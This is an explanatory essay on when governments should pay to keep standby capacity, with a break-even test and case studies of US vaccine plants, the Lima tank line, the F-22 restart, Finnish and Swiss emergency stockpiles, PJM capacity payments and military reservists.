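The vaccine was still late. Officials had told the public to expect 120 million to 160 million doses in October 2009, but fewer than 17 million shipped that month. Infections peaked in late October, and there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone who wanted it until late December. States and local governments eventually received about 127 million doses, but by then many people had lost interest. About half of adults had been willing to get vaccinated when the outbreak began, but only 23% did.

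Some experts in GAO's *Influenza Vaccine Technologies* (2011) blamed the delay on egg-based production and on how little vaccine the United States could make at home. Regular work had kept the factories usable, but production was still slow.

The government has since helped pay for newer production methods. Kadlec (2019), in testimony as head of the health department's preparedness office, described two new vaccines, one grown in animal cells and one made by genetic engineering. Each added manufacturing capacity in the United States, where there had previously been a single egg-based plant. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that in December 2019 the department agreed to pay Sanofi $226 million over six years to raise its capacity for the genetically engineered vaccine to nearly 100 million doses. That is about $38 million a year, within the range that BARDA thought would keep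 one of its own centres ready. No influenza pandemic has yet tested the larger system.

### Readiness contracts now

The United States also stores bulk vaccine against the influenza strains most likely to cause a pandemic. In response to bird flu, BARDA gave CSL Seqirus, Sanofi and GSK $72 million to put some of this vaccine into vials and syringes and to make more, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK, Sanofi, CSL nab $72M in BARDA funding to boost bird flu*. ASPR announced that Sanofi agreed to maintain its year-round egg supply as part of the same effort.

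In August 2026 BARDA invited bids for the next round of contracts, which could run for ten years. It expects a pandemic to require 660 million doses, two for each American. Yet each contract guarantees the manufacturer only $50,000, and anything more depends on the orders BARDA chooses to place. The 2012 centres also depended on optional orders, most of which never came. An influenza manufacturer can survive a few years with few such orders because it has seasonal vaccine to sell.

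Those sales are now falling in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Flu Vaccination Decline Raises Fears of a Deadlier US Winter* (2025) reports that CSL, which owns CSL Seqirus, forecast that vaccination rates would drop by 12% in the 2025–26 season, and by 14% among people aged 65 and over. Fierce Pharma's *CSL delays flu vaccine unit spinoff as US immunization rates plummet* reports that the company has postponed spinning off its vaccine business because of the volatile American market. If the decline continues, manufacturers may close lines, and the government would have to pay more to keep the same reserve.

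Canada also pays an established manufacturer to stay ready. Under a contract announced in March 2026, CSL Seqirus must rapidly make and deliver a cell-based vaccine if the World Health Organization declares an influenza pandemic (CSL Seqirus, 2026). The previous contract was for an egg-based vaccine.

British public money helped to build the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, a dedicated emergency plant, but in 2022 its owners sold the unfinished site to Catalent, a contract drug manufacturer. The centre never had to respond to an emergency, so we don't know whether the original plan would have worked.

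### Was idleness to blame?

There is fairly good evidence that everyday production keeps a factory usable, but weaker evidence that paying for an idle one does not. BARDA officials told GAO that without regular work the centres could not hire enough experienced staff or properly test their equipment and quality systems, and so had to learn during the pandemic. Emergent told the FDA that a sudden increase in production had strained a plant running at full capacity for the first time. BARDA and Emergent both had reasons to blame a lack of earlier work rather than their own decisions. But Emergent also wrote in reports from the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience, which fits their account.

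The second half is untested, because BARDA never paid the centres enough to stay ready. The $27 million monthly fee came later and reserved space in a plant that inspectors had already found unfit about two months before production began. A smaller fee paid from 2012 and spent on permanent staff and practice batches might have produced a better factory.

Lack of practice also can't fully explain what happened at Bayview. Emergent lost all 225 million doses it made after the August 2021 restart, even though it had by then spent about nine months making vaccine on a commercial scale and had received extensive outside help. Management was at fault too. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that marked two containers of vaccine as having a possible quality problem, and they put the tags back that evening.

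Better oversight could have limited the damage. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, admitted that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience would carry over. Robert Kadlec, whose office awarded the contract, had earlier earned at least $360,000 as a consultant to Emergent. He told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April 2020 findings before the award. The investigators were Democrats examining a Trump administration contract, but much of their evidence consists of Emergent's own emails and federal inspection records. Idleness had also weakened oversight, because BARDA officials found it hard to assess a factory that wasn't making anything.

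The two kinds of factory also had different tasks. Influenza manufacturers change the strain from year to year but can keep the same basic process, while Bayview had to learn to make two unfamiliar vaccines at once in the same building. An experienced influenza plant might have struggled with that too. Everyday production therefore helps most when the emergency product resembles the ordinary one.

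BARDA's plan to replace the centres relies on large manufacturers whose commercial work keeps their staff in practice. When GAO reviewed the plan in 2023, the plan had no dedicated budget, and BARDA had half the contracting staff it needed for its existing work. Officials at one of the original centres warned that without regular orders the new programme would be an "on-paper" exercise.

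## When is holding capacity cheaper than rebuilding it?

Whether a government should pay $30 million to $60 million a year to keep a vaccine plant ready depends on how likely it is to need the plant and how much harm people would suffer while waiting for a new one.

### A break-even test

Holding capacity costs less on average than rebuilding it if:

h < p × (R + D × m)

Here h is the yearly holding cost and p is the chance that an emergency requires the capacity in any one year. R is the extra cost of rebuilding in a crisis, D is the damage from each month of delay, and m is the number of months of delay that holding avoids. D can include deaths and illness if the government puts a price on them.

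A hypothetical laboratory costs $22 million a year to keep ready. The government estimates a 5% chance each year of needing it. Rebuilding it in a crisis would cost an extra $30 million and take 24 months.

A 5% yearly chance means one emergency every 20 years on average. Over those 20 years the government would pay $440 million to hold the laboratory. It would avoid $30 million in rebuilding costs, so the delay has to cost at least $410 million for holding to pay:

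D = ($22 million ÷ 0.05 − $30 million) ÷ 24 ≈ $17 million a month

In this example, doubling the rebuilding cost, R, to $60 million would lower the threshold only to about $16 million a month. The case for the laboratory therefore depends almost entirely on the damage done during the wait, and officials who argue only about the price of rebuilding can easily get the decision wrong.

### Paying for capacity that doesn't work

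The calculation so far assumes that the laboratory works when the government calls on it. If it works only some of the time, the government pays the full holding cost but gets only part of the benefit. With q as the chance that it works, the test becomes:

h < p × q × (R + D × m)

If q is 40%, holding capacity is cheaper than rebuilding it only when the delay costs more than about $45 million a month, compared with $17 million for a laboratory that always works. A q of 40% is plausible, since the US reserve cargo fleet's readiness was about 41% in the 2019 test.

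Decay can therefore make a laboratory not worth holding even if the threat stays the same. Suppose each month of delay would cost $30 million. A fully working laboratory is then worth $37.5 million a year, more than the $22 million it costs. Now suppose a finance ministry saves $4 million a year by cutting upkeep, and q falls to 40%. The government then pays $18 million a year for a laboratory worth $15 million a year. Restoring the upkeep would be the best option, but even closing the laboratory would be better than carrying on.

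The true loss may be larger, because a government that believes it is ready may not start rebuilding until the emergency exposes the problem.

### The tank line at Lima

In the early 2010s, the US Army and General Dynamics argued publicly over whether to pause the country's only tank production line, in Lima, Ohio. The Army had more Abrams tanks than it needed, and on average they had last been overhauled two and a half years earlier. It wanted to stop buying upgrades until 2017, when a new version would be ready.

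Army Secretary John McHugh told Congress that closing and reopening the tank line would cost $600 million to $800 million, while keeping it running would cost nearly $3 billion, according to Defense News' *U.S. Army Tells Congress* (2012). General Dynamics put the cost of closing and reopening at $1.6 billion. They disagreed most about the cost of reopening, which the Army put at $400 million and the company at $997 million. *The Army's tank trap* (2012) noted that it was unclear whether the Army had counted the cost to suppliers.

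The Army planned to restart the line in 2017, so it was almost certain to pay for reopening. The yearly probability in the test applies only to an emergency during the pause. Without an emergency, pausing was about $1.4 billion cheaper even on the company's figure, provided that keeping the line running really cost $3 billion.

That $3 billion figure, which was based on the Army buying 70 tanks a year, is doubtful. General Dynamics was offering to upgrade 33 tanks for $181 million, or about $5.5 million each. At that price, 70 tanks a year for three years would cost about $1.2 billion. This is more than the Army's estimate for a pause and less than the company's, so whether keeping the plant open is cheaper than pausing it depends on whose restart figure is right. A congressional source told Inside Defense, in *House Lawmaker Brings In GAO To Referee Abrams Tank Plant Debate* (2012), that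 neither side had a detailed, reliable analysis of how many tanks the plant needed to build.

The two sides also used different figures for the minimum sustaining rate. General Dynamics said that Lima needed 120 complete tanks a year, or 150 "tank equivalents" including kits and upgrades. The Army's figure of 70 came from an earlier company calculation, which assumed that other work would supply the equivalent of 50 more. Foreign orders could therefore reduce the cost to the United States, but nobody could be sure when they would arrive.

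Congress kept the line open with $255 million for 2012 to upgrade 46 tanks (Toledo Blade, *Lima tank plant faces risk of 3-year production hiatus*, 2012). It provided another $183 million after the Army's chief of staff testified against more tanks, and $120 million for fiscal year 2015 (Sisk, *Congress Again Buys Abrams Tanks the Army Doesn't Want*, 2014). Representative Mike Turner of Ohio said the $120 million would protect the plant's skilled workers. Jobs in Ohio may have mattered as much as readiness.

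Those three sums come to $558 million, far less than the $3 billion the Army had warned of. Foreign customers probably lowered the total by paying some of the plant's fixed costs. But pausing production might have been cheaper. According to Vergun (2013), in *Army Secretary Favors ‘Third-party’ Approach to Engage Congress*, McHugh said RAND had put the cost of closing and reopening the plant at $342 million. On that estimate, Congress paid at least $216 million more than a pause would have cost, but it also got upgraded tanks and some protection against an emergency.

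Some evidence also suggests that supporters of the line overstated the danger to suppliers. General Dynamics had about 880 suppliers for the Abrams, many of them small. A study that the Army gave Congress in 2014 found spare capacity across the combat vehicle industry and only a few critical suppliers at risk. GAO's *Army Combat Vehicles* (2015) judged the study's findings reasonable. But by then Congress had been adding money for two years, which may have kept some suppliers in business.

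### Did later demand prove Congress right?

The plant did get busy again. Its workforce fell from about 1,250 in 2009 to 400 before nearly $2 billion in new orders for tanks and other armoured vehicles arrived, according to the Lexington Institute, a think tank that favours tank production. In 2020 General Dynamics received a $4.6 billion contract for Abrams upgrades. By February 2023 the plant was helping to build tanks for use against the Russian army (Baldor, 2023, *A small city in Ohio is helping build a fleet of tanks*). The Army has since ordered $67 million of transmissions and support for its 2027 tanks (Singsit, 2026, *Allison wins $67m US Army contract for Abrams tank transmissions*).

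This shows that the United States still needed a tank plant, which the Army had never denied. It planned to reopen the plant in 2017, before most of these orders, so a pause would have delayed them only if the restart had run years late. The fall to 400 workers also shows that an open line can lose most of its workers, so Congress had not preserved the plant's 2009 capacity.

### How costly would delay have to be?

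Twenty years earlier, Congress's budget analysts had compared three ways of holding the same industry after the Cold War. Their report, the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for the U.S. Tank Industrial Base* (1993), estimated how long each would take to reach 120 tanks a month:

| Option | Long-run cost per year | Months to reach 120 tanks a month | Cost of getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
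| Close the line and store the equipment | $40 million | 72 | $1.11 billion |
| Convert older tanks | $250–650 million | 56 | $530 million |
| Build 120 new tanks a year | $740 million | 47 | $600 million |

Compared with storage, building new tanks at a low rate costs $700 million more a year. In return, it saves $510 million on the restart and 25 months of delay. At a 5% yearly chance of need, the break-even damage is:

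D = ($700 million ÷ 0.05 − $510 million) ÷ 25 ≈ $540 million a month

For the cheapest conversion programme, the threshold is about $226 million a month, though that programme would convert fewer tanks and might not save the full 16 months. Both thresholds would be lower if the Army valued the extra tanks, but it probably would not have valued them much, because the budget office expected either option to improve the fleet's capability by only 2% or 3%.

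A long war could easily do more than $540 million of damage a month, but a 5% yearly chance of a war that needs 120 new tanks a month seems high. At 1%, the threshold rises to about $2.8 billion a month.

The low-rate line would also take almost four years to reach full output. In a one-year war, keeping it open would prevent almost no delay, and the Army would have to fight with the thousands of tanks it already owned. A planner should count only the months of delay that fall within the emergency.

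### Restarting the F-22

The US Air Force bought 187 F-22 stealth fighters before production ended. Before the Pentagon decided to close the line, RAND compared ways of buying 75 more in a study later published as *Ending F-22A Production* (2010). Continuing at the normal rate would have cost $13 billion, building five a year for three years before speeding up again $16 billion, and closing the line for two years and then restarting it $17 billion. Keeping the line open at the slow rate would therefore have saved only $1 billion compared with the two-year closure, and only if the Air Force went on to buy all 75.

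A longer closure was much more expensive to reverse. In June 2017 the Air Force Secretary, Heather Wilson, said restarting production would cost $7 billion to $10 billion before the first aircraft was built, then about $200 million per aircraft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. Rogoway and Trevithick later obtained the study behind these figures, as reported in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018). The study estimated a start-up cost of $9.9 billion over five years, and a total of $50.3 billion for 194 aircraft.

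The Air Force had kept about 95% of the tools, and refurbishing them would cost only $228 million. But the factory space was gone or in use for other aircraft, and requalifying suppliers would cost $1.2 billion. The largest cost was $5.8 billion to redesign four subsystems, including a radar and an engine that were no longer in production. Rogoway and Trevithick thought the start-up cost was oddly high and suspected that the Air Force had already decided on its answer. One of the four redesigns was a placeholder for problems not yet found, so the estimate included a margin.

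Even so, RAND had put the cost of shutdown, a two-year gap and restart at only $513 million, excluding the aircraft themselves. The two estimates cover different work, but the contrast suggests that R can rise steeply as parts go out of production. A government that closes a line should not assume that restarting it in ten years will cost what it would today.

A $9.9 billion restart cost does not by itself show that the Air Force should have kept the production line running. At a 5% yearly chance of need, avoiding that cost is worth about $490 million a year. Building five aircraft a year at RAND's average price of $213 million would have cost more than twice that. The extra spending would have been justified only if the Air Force wanted the aircraft themselves or expected heavy losses from delay. The Air Force would also have had to pay for some of the redesign while the line was running,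 as parts became obsolete.

### Uncertain odds and other uses of the money

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a rare emergency to within a percentage point. Army planners in the 1990s misjudged even ordinary demand for tanks, according to the Lexington Institute's *Shutting Down Army Tank Plant May Be A Bad Idea*, which cites large orders from Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

One way round this is to work out how likely the emergency would have to be for holding to pay. For the invented laboratory, the answers are:

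| Damage from each month of delay | Yearly chance needed if the laboratory always works | Yearly chance needed if it works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.1% | 20% |
| $20 million | 4.3% | 11% |
| $50 million | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| $100 million | 0.9% | 2.3% |

If experts put the chance of a crisis between 2% and 6%, they don't need to agree on an exact number when a month's delay costs $100 million and the laboratory works, because holding capacity is then cheaper than rebuilding it across the whole range. When a month's delay costs $10 million, holding isn't cheaper anywhere in that range. The exact probability affects the decision only in cases between these two.

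Passing the test does not justify holding capacity if the same money would do more good elsewhere. When delay costs $30 million a month, the working laboratory returns about $1.70 in avoided losses for each dollar spent, so a programme that returns $3 per dollar should come first. The Army argued similarly about Lima. It was cutting 80,000 soldiers, and its generals said that aircraft and battlefield communications were more urgent than tanks.

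### Keeping the slowest part

Governments can also hold part of a capacity. Birkler and colleagues (1993), in *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, studied 11 aircraft programmes that manufacturers had restarted or seriously considered restarting. They found that a smart shutdown was cheap, could even cost less than disposing of the tools under normal rules, and might save hundreds of millions of dollars later.

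The F-22 shows the limits of keeping only the tools. Partial holding is most useful when it preserves whatever would take longest to replace. For the Abrams in 1993, that was the special armour. The Army expected to need two years to recertify the armour plant after a long closure, another 18 months to make the first set of armour, and nine months to assemble the first tank. Spending more on the assembly line would not have shortened the 42-month wait for armour.

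Some delays come from rules that a government can change. The Congressional Budget Office noted that officials could waive or speed up the recertification in an emergency. Retraining is harder to speed up, and the Army thought it could take six months for an armour welder. The budget office suggested paying former workers a small sum to keep their addresses current with the government. This would save time in finding them, though they might have forgotten some of the work.

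### When is letting go right?

A government should let capacity go when holding it fails the test at every plausible probability, or when a stock or substitute can cover the need. Birkler and colleagues applied a similar screen to 115 American weapon systems. They looked for systems that were going out of production, might suffer heavy losses in a war, and would be hard to replace with anything else. Only 30% qualified as candidates for a restart, so even a cheap, careful shutdown would have been wasted on most of the others.

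Closing a facility also makes more sense when warning of a threat comes early. A production line that takes six years to restart can safely close if officials would see the threat six years ahead and act on it at once. The second condition is harder to meet, because governments often recognise a threat well before they agree to pay for a response.

Obsolescence is another good reason to stop holding capacity. The F-22 study argued that more F-22s would not meet future needs and that the Air Force should work on a successor, according to The National Interest's *A New Report Reveals Why There Won't Be Any 'New' F-22 Raptors*. The newest Abrams, which the Army showed in January 2026, has a different engine and transmission, as Bloomberg reported in *Army Displays New Version of Abrams Tank at Detroit Auto Show* (2026). Paying indefinitely to preserve the old engine line would make little sense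 once the Army no longer needs engines or spare parts from it.

Closing the last facility of its kind is riskier than closing one of several, because the government can't recruit trained workers from similar factories if it needs to restart. Birkler and colleagues warned that their restart figures came from industries that could still hire such workers, and that a restart might be much less practical once a generation of them had dispersed. Lima had no American equivalent, so closing it was riskier than the Army's restart estimate suggested.

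## Which arrangements have kept standby capacity alive?

A government that holds standby capacity has to keep it from decaying, running out or losing its funding. For decades, Finland and Switzerland have kept months' worth of fuel and food in reserve by paying for them largely outside the yearly budget. Both still entered the COVID-19 pandemic with too few masks.

### Finland's energy levy

Finland pays for its emergency stocks mainly with a small charge on energy. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, and the National Emergency Supply Agency has managed this fund since 1993. The government requires the country to hold enough imported fuel for five months of normal use and enough grain to feed people for six.

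Unlike the American stockpile, the fund doesn't need a vote every year, so ordinary budget fights threaten it less. But its income has shrunk without anyone cutting it. Parliament introduced the levy in 1992 and didn't adjust it for inflation for at least thirty years. The levy also fell mostly on fossil fuels, and Finns have been switching away from them. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that yearly revenue had almost halved in real terms since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling.

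The fund's €2.1 billion balance sheet hid the problem, because most of it was stockpiled goods and only a small part was cash.

Some other government agencies had also begun to rely on the fund to pay for critical work they had not budgeted for, including salaries at the National Cyber Security Centre. Protecting one source of money can thus weaken preparedness elsewhere, because a ministry has less reason to pay for something the fund will cover.

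In April 2026, a new law dealt with part of this by raising the levy and moving most of it from fossil fuels to electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The agency expects revenue to rise from about €66 million in 2026 to €92 million in 2027, or roughly €16 per person in Finland. The state budget now pays the agency's running costs of about €25 million a year, according to the agency's *Funding*. This leaves more of the levy for preparedness, but it makes the people who manage the stocks depend on yearly budget decisions.

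### The masks in the Finnish stores

When Finland opened its emergency stores in March 2020, some of the masks were out-of-date respirators bought for the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om föråldrade produkter i försörjningsberedskapslagret* (Parliament of Finland, 2020), a minister's reply to a member of parliament, explains that the agency managing the stores continuously rotated its other stocks but had never meant to keep these respirators as a reserve. It had neither used nor destroyed them.

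VTT, a state research centre, tested the old masks in February 2020 and found that they met at least the P2 standard, one of the two levels the World Health Organization recommended. The government then let hospitals have them.

The agency had too little protective equipment, partly because no law clearly required it to hold any for such an outbreak. The national pandemic plan gave that job mainly to hospitals and care providers, some of which found they needed more.

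Finland therefore had to buy masks when other countries wanted them too. Two million masks from China were unsuitable for hospitals, according to Business Recorder's *Finland discovers masks bought from China not hospital-safe*. ScandAsia's *Finnish prosecutor drops charges against payday lender over failed Chinese mask deal* reports that in one failed deal the agency paid €4.9 million for masks that did not meet hospital standards, and received fewer than promised. An inquiry found that the agency's managers had repeatedly failed to follow procurement law and their own rules. The agency's head resigned on 10 April, according to Parliament of Finland's *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om oklarheter i Försörjningsberedskapscentralens upphandlingsprocess* (2020).

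The stockpile was supposed to give the agency time to make emergency purchases, but the agency was not ready to make them safely. The National Audit Office of Finland later recommended that the agency be able to bring in procurement staff quickly in a crisis. The same audit judged that Finland had mostly done well. Protective equipment was the worst problem, but food supply and critical industry avoided disruption, and the fund paid quickly to keep cargo ships running.

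*Lessons from Coronavirus* (2020), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Finland should "stockpile capacity" instead of materials, mainly by training more people. Experienced buyers might well have spotted the faulty masks, but they would still have been competing for a scarce product. A larger stock would have given them more time to check what they were buying.

### Swiss stocks in private warehouses

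Switzerland requires companies to hold most of its emergency stocks. A company that imports more than a set amount of an essential good must sign a contract to store a certain quantity of it. About 280 companies held such stocks at the end of 2025, according to *Strategic stockpiling*, a guide from the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES). The companies own the goods, sell them through their normal channels and replace what they sell.

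Private industry bodies collect charges on imports or on first sales within Switzerland. They use the money to compensate companies holding compulsory stocks for storage, insurance and tied-up capital. Consumers usually cover the cost through higher prices, according to FONES's *Funding of compulsory stocks*. The federal government guarantees bank loans for the stocks and allows extra tax write-offs, so its spending is small.

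The stocks cover three to four months of normal demand for basic foods, four and a half months for petrol, diesel and heating oil, and three months for aviation fuel. FONES's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) valued them at CHF 3.6 billion at the end of 2022. Energy accounted for 80% of that and medicines for just over 1%.

Holding them cost CHF 116 million that year, or CHF 13 a person:

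yearly cost ÷ value of the stock = CHF 116 million ÷ CHF 3,619 million ≈ 3.2%

Replacing masks with a five-year shelf life costs 20% of their value each year. The Swiss system avoids most of that cost because companies sell the goods before they expire. Fuel also keeps longer than masks, and low interest rates helped keep costs down in 2022.

The Swiss system has shrunk a lot since 1995, when it cost CHF 307 million, or CHF 43 a person. Most of the saving came from holding less oil. Some of that reduction was deliberate and some was automatic, because the government sets most targets from average demand over the past three years. When the Swiss burn less fuel, the required stock shrinks along with the income from the charges. Finland had no such link, so its revenue fell while its costs rose. The Swiss oil industry's fund has even accumulated money because companies repaid loans as their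 stocks shrank, so it has charged nothing on petrol since 2024, according to FONES's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026).

Inspectors check that the goods exist. In 2025 they made more than 800 visits and found 19 breaches. Real shortages are a better test, and the stocks have passed several. In autumn 2022, low water on the Rhine and rail problems threatened oil imports, and FONES says the stocks met normal demand throughout. Between 2019 and 2022 the government drew on its medicine stocks 416 times.

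But a legal duty to hold a product is of little use when nobody can buy it. At the end of 2025, the stock of general immunoglobulins, antibodies taken from donated blood, was 85% below target. Supply had been so poor that the government suspended the duty for the year. Aviation fuel stocks were 26% below target, although FONES considers such deviations normal in a volatile market.

The duty can also disappear when the government reforms the market that supports it. Until the end of 2018, the company Alcosuisse held 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes of ethanol for the state, about three months of normal demand. Switzerland then opened its ethanol market to competition and the requirement lapsed. In 2020, new disinfectant producers ran short of ethanol, though Alcosuisse's existing customers did not. That year the government approved CHF 5.82 million for an interim reserve, according to Bloomberg's *Switzerland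 Restores Strategic Ethanol Reserve Two Years After Emptying It* (2020). Alcosuisse now holds 6,000 tonnes under a contract that the government pays for directly.

### Why rotation works for fuel but not for masks

Switzerland did not need its food stocks in 2020, but it released about 20 medicines from its reserves. Masks were the weak point, as in Finland. *Zweckmässigkeit und Wirksamkeit der wirtschaftlichen Landesversorgung in der Covid-19-Pandemie* (2022), a report by the lower house's oversight committee (Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Nationalrates), describes what happened to the mask stock. The government bought 30 million surgical-type masks in 2004 and gave half of them to the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, in 2009. Its pandemic commission then decided not to refill the stock.

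Officials had considered adding masks to the compulsory stocks. They rejected the idea because a pandemic would require far more masks than people normally use, so companies would have had to destroy many of them unsold.

The problem comes down to how sharply demand rises:

months of crisis cover = months of normal use in stock ÷ increase in demand

People burn about as much fuel in a supply crisis as they did before it, so a stock meant to last four and a half months lasts about that long. But if hospitals use masks ten times as fast in a pandemic, four and a half months of normal supply lasts only two weeks.

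The Swiss pandemic plan recommended that hospitals and care homes keep enough stock for four and a half months. Hospitals could probably have rotated much more, since FONES told the committee that expiry is hardly a problem for stocks of up to a year's normal use. If use rose to ten times the normal rate, a year's supply would last about five weeks. That is longer than the emergency contracts of spring 2020 took to sign, but some of the goods took longer than five weeks to arrive.

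Cost and weak enforcement mattered more than shelf life. The cantons rejected compulsory stocks as too expensive. Hospitals and care homes preferred recommendations, and nobody regularly checked whether they followed them. A 2016 survey found that they held more than 160% of the recommended surgical-type masks but only 65% of the recommended respirators. Three suppliers held another 170,000 respirators under contract, far too few to close a national gap. The committee regretted that the government had not made the recommendations binding.

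Finland requires drug companies to hold reserve stocks of medicines and compensates them for the capital this ties up. It pays them yearly interest on the value of the stock, at a legal reference rate plus two percentage points, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Applying for compensation for the compulsory stockpiling of medications for 2025* (2025). If the reference rate were 2%, a company holding €1 million of medicine in reserve would receive €40,000 a year. The payment removes much of the incentive to let the stock run down, and the company can sell each batch before it expires.

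Rotation prevents atrophy, but after a crisis has emptied the shelves, somebody must still make the holder refill them.

### Storing ingredients instead of drugs

Governments can also store a medicine's active ingredients and turn them into finished drugs when needed. The United States set up such a reserve in 2020 but left it almost empty. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the health department to fill it, aiming for a six-month supply of about 26 critical drugs. ASPR (2026) reports that the first ingredients went into storage at the end of 2025. The reserve now includes ingredients for antibiotics, painkillers, asthma drugs and several other classes of drug.

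Ingredients can keep longer than finished drugs, and manufacturers can decide later whether to make tablets or injections. The reserve also protects the country if foreign suppliers stop exporting ingredients. But if the United States lacks factories to finish the drugs, the bottleneck just moves from ingredients to manufacturing. ASPR is therefore also working with 14 companies to make more than 30 medicines domestically.

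Switzerland stores 81 tonnes of plastic granules and additives, enough for about 2.5 million half-litre disinfectant bottles. During the pandemic, the country had enough granules but ran short of containers because its factories could not make them fast enough. An ingredient reserve therefore needs both an inventory check and a production test, in which a manufacturer turns some of the stock into usable medicine by a deadline.

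### BioShield's ten-year promise

The United States also tried protected money. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys new medicines for the stockpile. Drug companies had little reason to develop these medicines if the government, the only likely buyer, might have no money by the time the products were ready. Setting the money aside in advance made the government's promise to buy them more credible.

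BioShield's fund was safer than a yearly appropriation, but Congress could still redirect it. It moved about $2.3 billion of the $5.6 billion, roughly 40%, to other uses, mostly drug research and influenza preparedness. These uses were related, and the research may have helped to produce medicines that BioShield later bought. Still, a company that had counted on the full amount would have found less money available for purchases than it expected.

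The fund also could not ensure that a product worked. In 2004 the government signed its first large contract, worth $877.5 million, with a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. It cancelled the contract two years later, after development problems, without receiving any vaccine. The government had agreed to pay on delivery, which protected taxpayers but left VaxGen with most of the risk.

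When the ten years ended, Congress went back to deciding the amount each year. It provided $255 million for fiscal year 2014, less than half the original average of $560 million. Funding later recovered and passed $800 million in 2023. The programme continued without its protected fund, but companies no longer had assurance of funding several years ahead. The Strategic National Stockpile, not the fund, was responsible for the upkeep of the fund's products.

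### Paying power plants to be available

Electricity grids need some power plants that run only on the coldest or hottest days. Sales on those days may not be enough to keep the plants open. In a capacity market, the grid operator pays these plants to be available and charges them a penalty if they fail to deliver in an emergency. Customers pay for this through their electricity bills.

PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, has one of the largest capacity markets. In the cold spell of January 2014, about 22% of its generating capacity was unavailable. PJM responded by making its penalties much harsher.

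Winter Storm Elliott tested the new rules in December 2022. At the worst point, about 47,000 megawatts of capacity had failed, nearly a quarter of PJM's total. Gas plants accounted for most of the failures, some because equipment froze and others because they could not get fuel. PJM had to use emergency measures and ask people to use less power to avoid cutting off its customers.

The penalties were large compared with the payments. In most of PJM's area, plants were earning $50 a day for each megawatt they promised:

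yearly payment per megawatt = $50 × 365 = $18,250

The penalty was about $3,000 for each megawatt-hour a plant failed to deliver, so six hours of failure cancelled a year's payment. The emergency periods totaled about 23 hours. PJM billed generators about $1.8 billion. After many of them objected, a settlement cut the total by nearly a third.

A slightly larger share of capacity failed in Elliott than in 2014, so the harsher penalties had not solved the problem. They may still have helped, because temperatures fell unusually fast and the storm struck on a holiday weekend, when fuel was harder to arrange. Nobody knows how many plants would have failed under the old rules. A plant's owner also cannot keep a gas well hundreds of miles away from freezing, whatever the penalty. The owner can store oil on site or pay for a firmer gas supply, but those precautions might have cost more than the capacity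 payment of $50 a day per megawatt.

The Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, two utilities in the south-east that don't rely on a capacity market, had to impose rolling blackouts during the same storm. But the south-east and PJM had different plants and surpluses to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that capacity payments prevented blackouts in PJM.

Capacity payments keep useful power plants from closing, and bad weather is frequent enough to test whether the plants work. The US government also paid a fee to reserve vaccine production at Bayview, but the manufacturer kept receiving it while the plant failed audits. Penalties for failing in an emergency would be harder to use when emergencies are rare. A vaccine plant that might go twenty years without a pandemic needs surprise tests in between, with money at stake each time.

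### Part-time experts and reservists

Governments can keep people on call by letting them do ordinary jobs between emergencies, much as companies rotate goods. About 250 experts from Swiss companies work part-time for the national supply organisation. They know how fuel, food and medicines currently reach customers, and their employers pay to keep that knowledge up to date.

The organisation convened its crisis team in February 2020, and the team met almost daily at first. Despite the organisation's expertise, FONES could not take charge of buying medical supplies, partly because it had too few staff and no wholesale licence. It told the Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Nationalrates that it was always prepared for crises, then added, to the committee's surprise, that this did not apply to one on the scale of COVID-19.

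Military reserves add paid training and a legal duty to turn up. Members of the US Army National Guard typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, and the law protects their civilian jobs when the government calls them up. Monthly practice is frequent enough to prevent much of the skill decay found in the training research, at least for tasks that come up every month. Units have less chance to rehearse large operations.

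During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Army called up three National Guard combat brigades meant to reinforce its regular divisions, but none of them reached the Gulf. One, the 48th Infantry Brigade from Georgia, reported for duty on 30 November 1990, and the Army certified it as ready on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. Many reserve transport, medical and supply units did serve there. Their members often did similar work in civilian life, and a truck company has less to coordinate than a brigade with tanks, artillery and thousands of soldiers.

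Part-time soldiers can still be worth the money despite the brigades' record. Getting a brigade ready in three months is much faster than building one from nothing, and the Army has sent many Guard units overseas since. Planners should count the months of training after a call-up as part of the rebuild time.

The weakness of disaster medical teams is that every region may need them at once. The US National Disaster Medical System enrols doctors, nurses and other health workers as part-time federal employees and pays them when they train or deploy. After a hurricane, it can move them from unaffected regions to the damaged one. In a pandemic, all regions are short of staff, and nurses who join a federal team leave shifts uncovered where they normally work. In 2020 GAO called on the health department to do more to ensure it had enough effectively trained responders.

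Paid training maintains reservists' skills, and their civilian jobs cover most of the cost of keeping them in reserve. But a reserve also needs leaders, equipment and authority, which neither provides. The White House pandemic office, with its borrowed staff and vacant director's post, showed the same problem.

### The designs compared

| Design | Source of money | Test of readiness | Known failure |
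|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish emergency fund | Levy on energy, outside the state budget | Checks on rotated stock, and the pandemic | Levy lost value; too few usable masks in 2020, then faulty purchases |
| Swiss company-held stocks | Charges on imports and first sales, mostly passed on to consumers | More than 800 inspections a year, and frequent real releases | No large mask stock in 2020; immunoglobulins 85% below target in 2025 |
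| Swiss hospital stocks | Hospitals' and care homes' own budgets | One survey, in 2016 | Respirators at 65% of the recommended level |
| US drug-ingredient reserve | Federal government | No emergency so far | Stood almost empty until 2025 |
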